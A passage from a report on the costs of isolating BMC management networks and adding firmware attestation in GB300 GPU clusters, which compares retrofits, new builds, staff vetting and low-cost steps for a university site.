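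The 30-minute delay is an assumption. *SIGMA* reports how much repair time automation saves, not how much isolation adds, but its figures can be used to estimate the cost of isolating a cluster badly. If an operator gave up automated repairs to avoid a bridge between the networks, and the average repair went from 5 hours back to 55.5, the cluster would lose 6,060 GPU-hours a month, worth about $17,500 at $2.88 per GPU-hour. That is 101 times the loss from a half-hour delay, and more than the assumed price of the relay server that would prevent the larger loss.

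An operator can replace the assumption with its own figure by recording when each repair ticket opens, when the engineer gets access and when the tray returns to service. If access regularly takes more than a few minutes, speeding up approvals is better than weakening the separation.

### Retrofit or new build

In a GB300 cluster, separating the management network later costs little more than doing it at the start. The management switches are already in the racks, and in NVIDIA's design their uplinks run into the core network. Staff have to install the aggregation switches and move 38 to 76 uplinks. If each uplink takes two people half an hour, moving 76 takes 76 staff-hours, or $9,500.

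The training run can continue during the work, since it does not use the management network's cables. Leak alarms do use them, so somebody should stay beside a rack while part of its management network is disconnected. Stopping the whole cluster for a day would waste about $80,000 of GPU time.

Older servers whose BMC shares the host's network port take more work to isolate. Each needs a cable, a switch port and perhaps an hour of labour, which together cost about $210 to $235. For a university with 200 such servers, the total is $42,000 to $47,000. If that is too expensive, a management VLAN on the existing port is a reasonable interim measure.

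Nobody can add a hardware root of trust to a finished chip. An operator that replaced a GB300 rack after two years to get better attestation would write off $3.4 million of the rack's deployed cost, before counting any resale proceeds. It is nearly always cheaper to restrict the old hardware's connections and require better attestation in the next purchase contract.

It also helps to plan buildings early. Thiergart and colleagues want AI companies to be able to switch to level 5 protection within six months of deciding to. This is possible only if the hardened rooms and suitable chips already exist. A company that is unsure whether it will need level 5 protection can at least reserve space for an enclave and separate cable routes.

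At the strictest sites, the main drawback may be that the hardware is less useful. RAND's *Highly Secure Inference Data Centers* (2026) concludes that centres for running models at level 5 can be built today with proven technology. But limited connectivity, fixed software and restricted physical access make them unsuitable for most purposes, and RAND recommends them for national security, emergency response and pilot projects.

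### Would the money do more elsewhere?

A security manager could reasonably object that stolen passwords and dishonest employees are more common problems than altered firmware. No publicly known theft of model weights has gone through a BMC, and an administrator with legitimate access can bypass much of the protection a separate network provides. On this view, the money should go first to vetting staff and fixing ordinary software.

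A company that spends $80 million on racks can afford both a separate management network and thorough background checks. Assuming a check with interviews costs $5,000, the most expensive separate network costs as much as 120 checks, and moving from logical to physical separation costs as much as 6 to 28.

For comparison, Guidepost Solutions' *The Next AI Arms Race Is About Fortifying DataCenters* quotes a consultant who puts advanced physical security at up to 5% of construction costs. If a building costs $10 million per megawatt, 5% for these 16 racks is about $1.1 million, nearly twice the highest estimate for the network.

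Vetting and software security also leave firmware unprotected. An AI company cannot vet every supplier employee who handles a BMC before delivery. Fully patching the operating system does not fix a flawed login on the controller beneath it, and an intruder can still reach the management network through an honest administrator's laptop. SecurityWeek reports that Lava puts firmware and hardware tampering first in its list of ten risks to AI data centres. But Lava sells data-centre security, so its list is weaker evidence than the flaws that it and others have demonstrated.

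Thiergart and colleagues propose rescreening staff every 13 to 18 months, depending on their access, but they doubt that private companies can vet people well enough for level 5 without government help. Two-person approval and a relay that blocks dangerous commands reduce the harm that someone missed by vetting can do.

The objection is stronger against attestation than against the network, because a company can buy network equipment, while attestation takes up engineers who could be fixing other weaknesses. A site that still lets administrators log in without a second factor should fix that before it builds a verifier. A company with secret model weights needs both measures, and a company that rents out whole servers has to check firmware between customers whatever else it spends money on.

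### Steps that any site can afford

The rules suggested earlier for a university with 200 GPU servers need no special chips and hardly any new equipment beyond a small server for the bastion. Replacing the BMCs' factory passwords and switching off IPMI, the sideband and the host's channel to the BMC take only staff time.

All of this would cost the university about $15,000 to $25,000, including 80 hours of work. Blocking the routes to the BMCs and changing the passwords should come first, because they stop the attackers a site like this is most likely to face.
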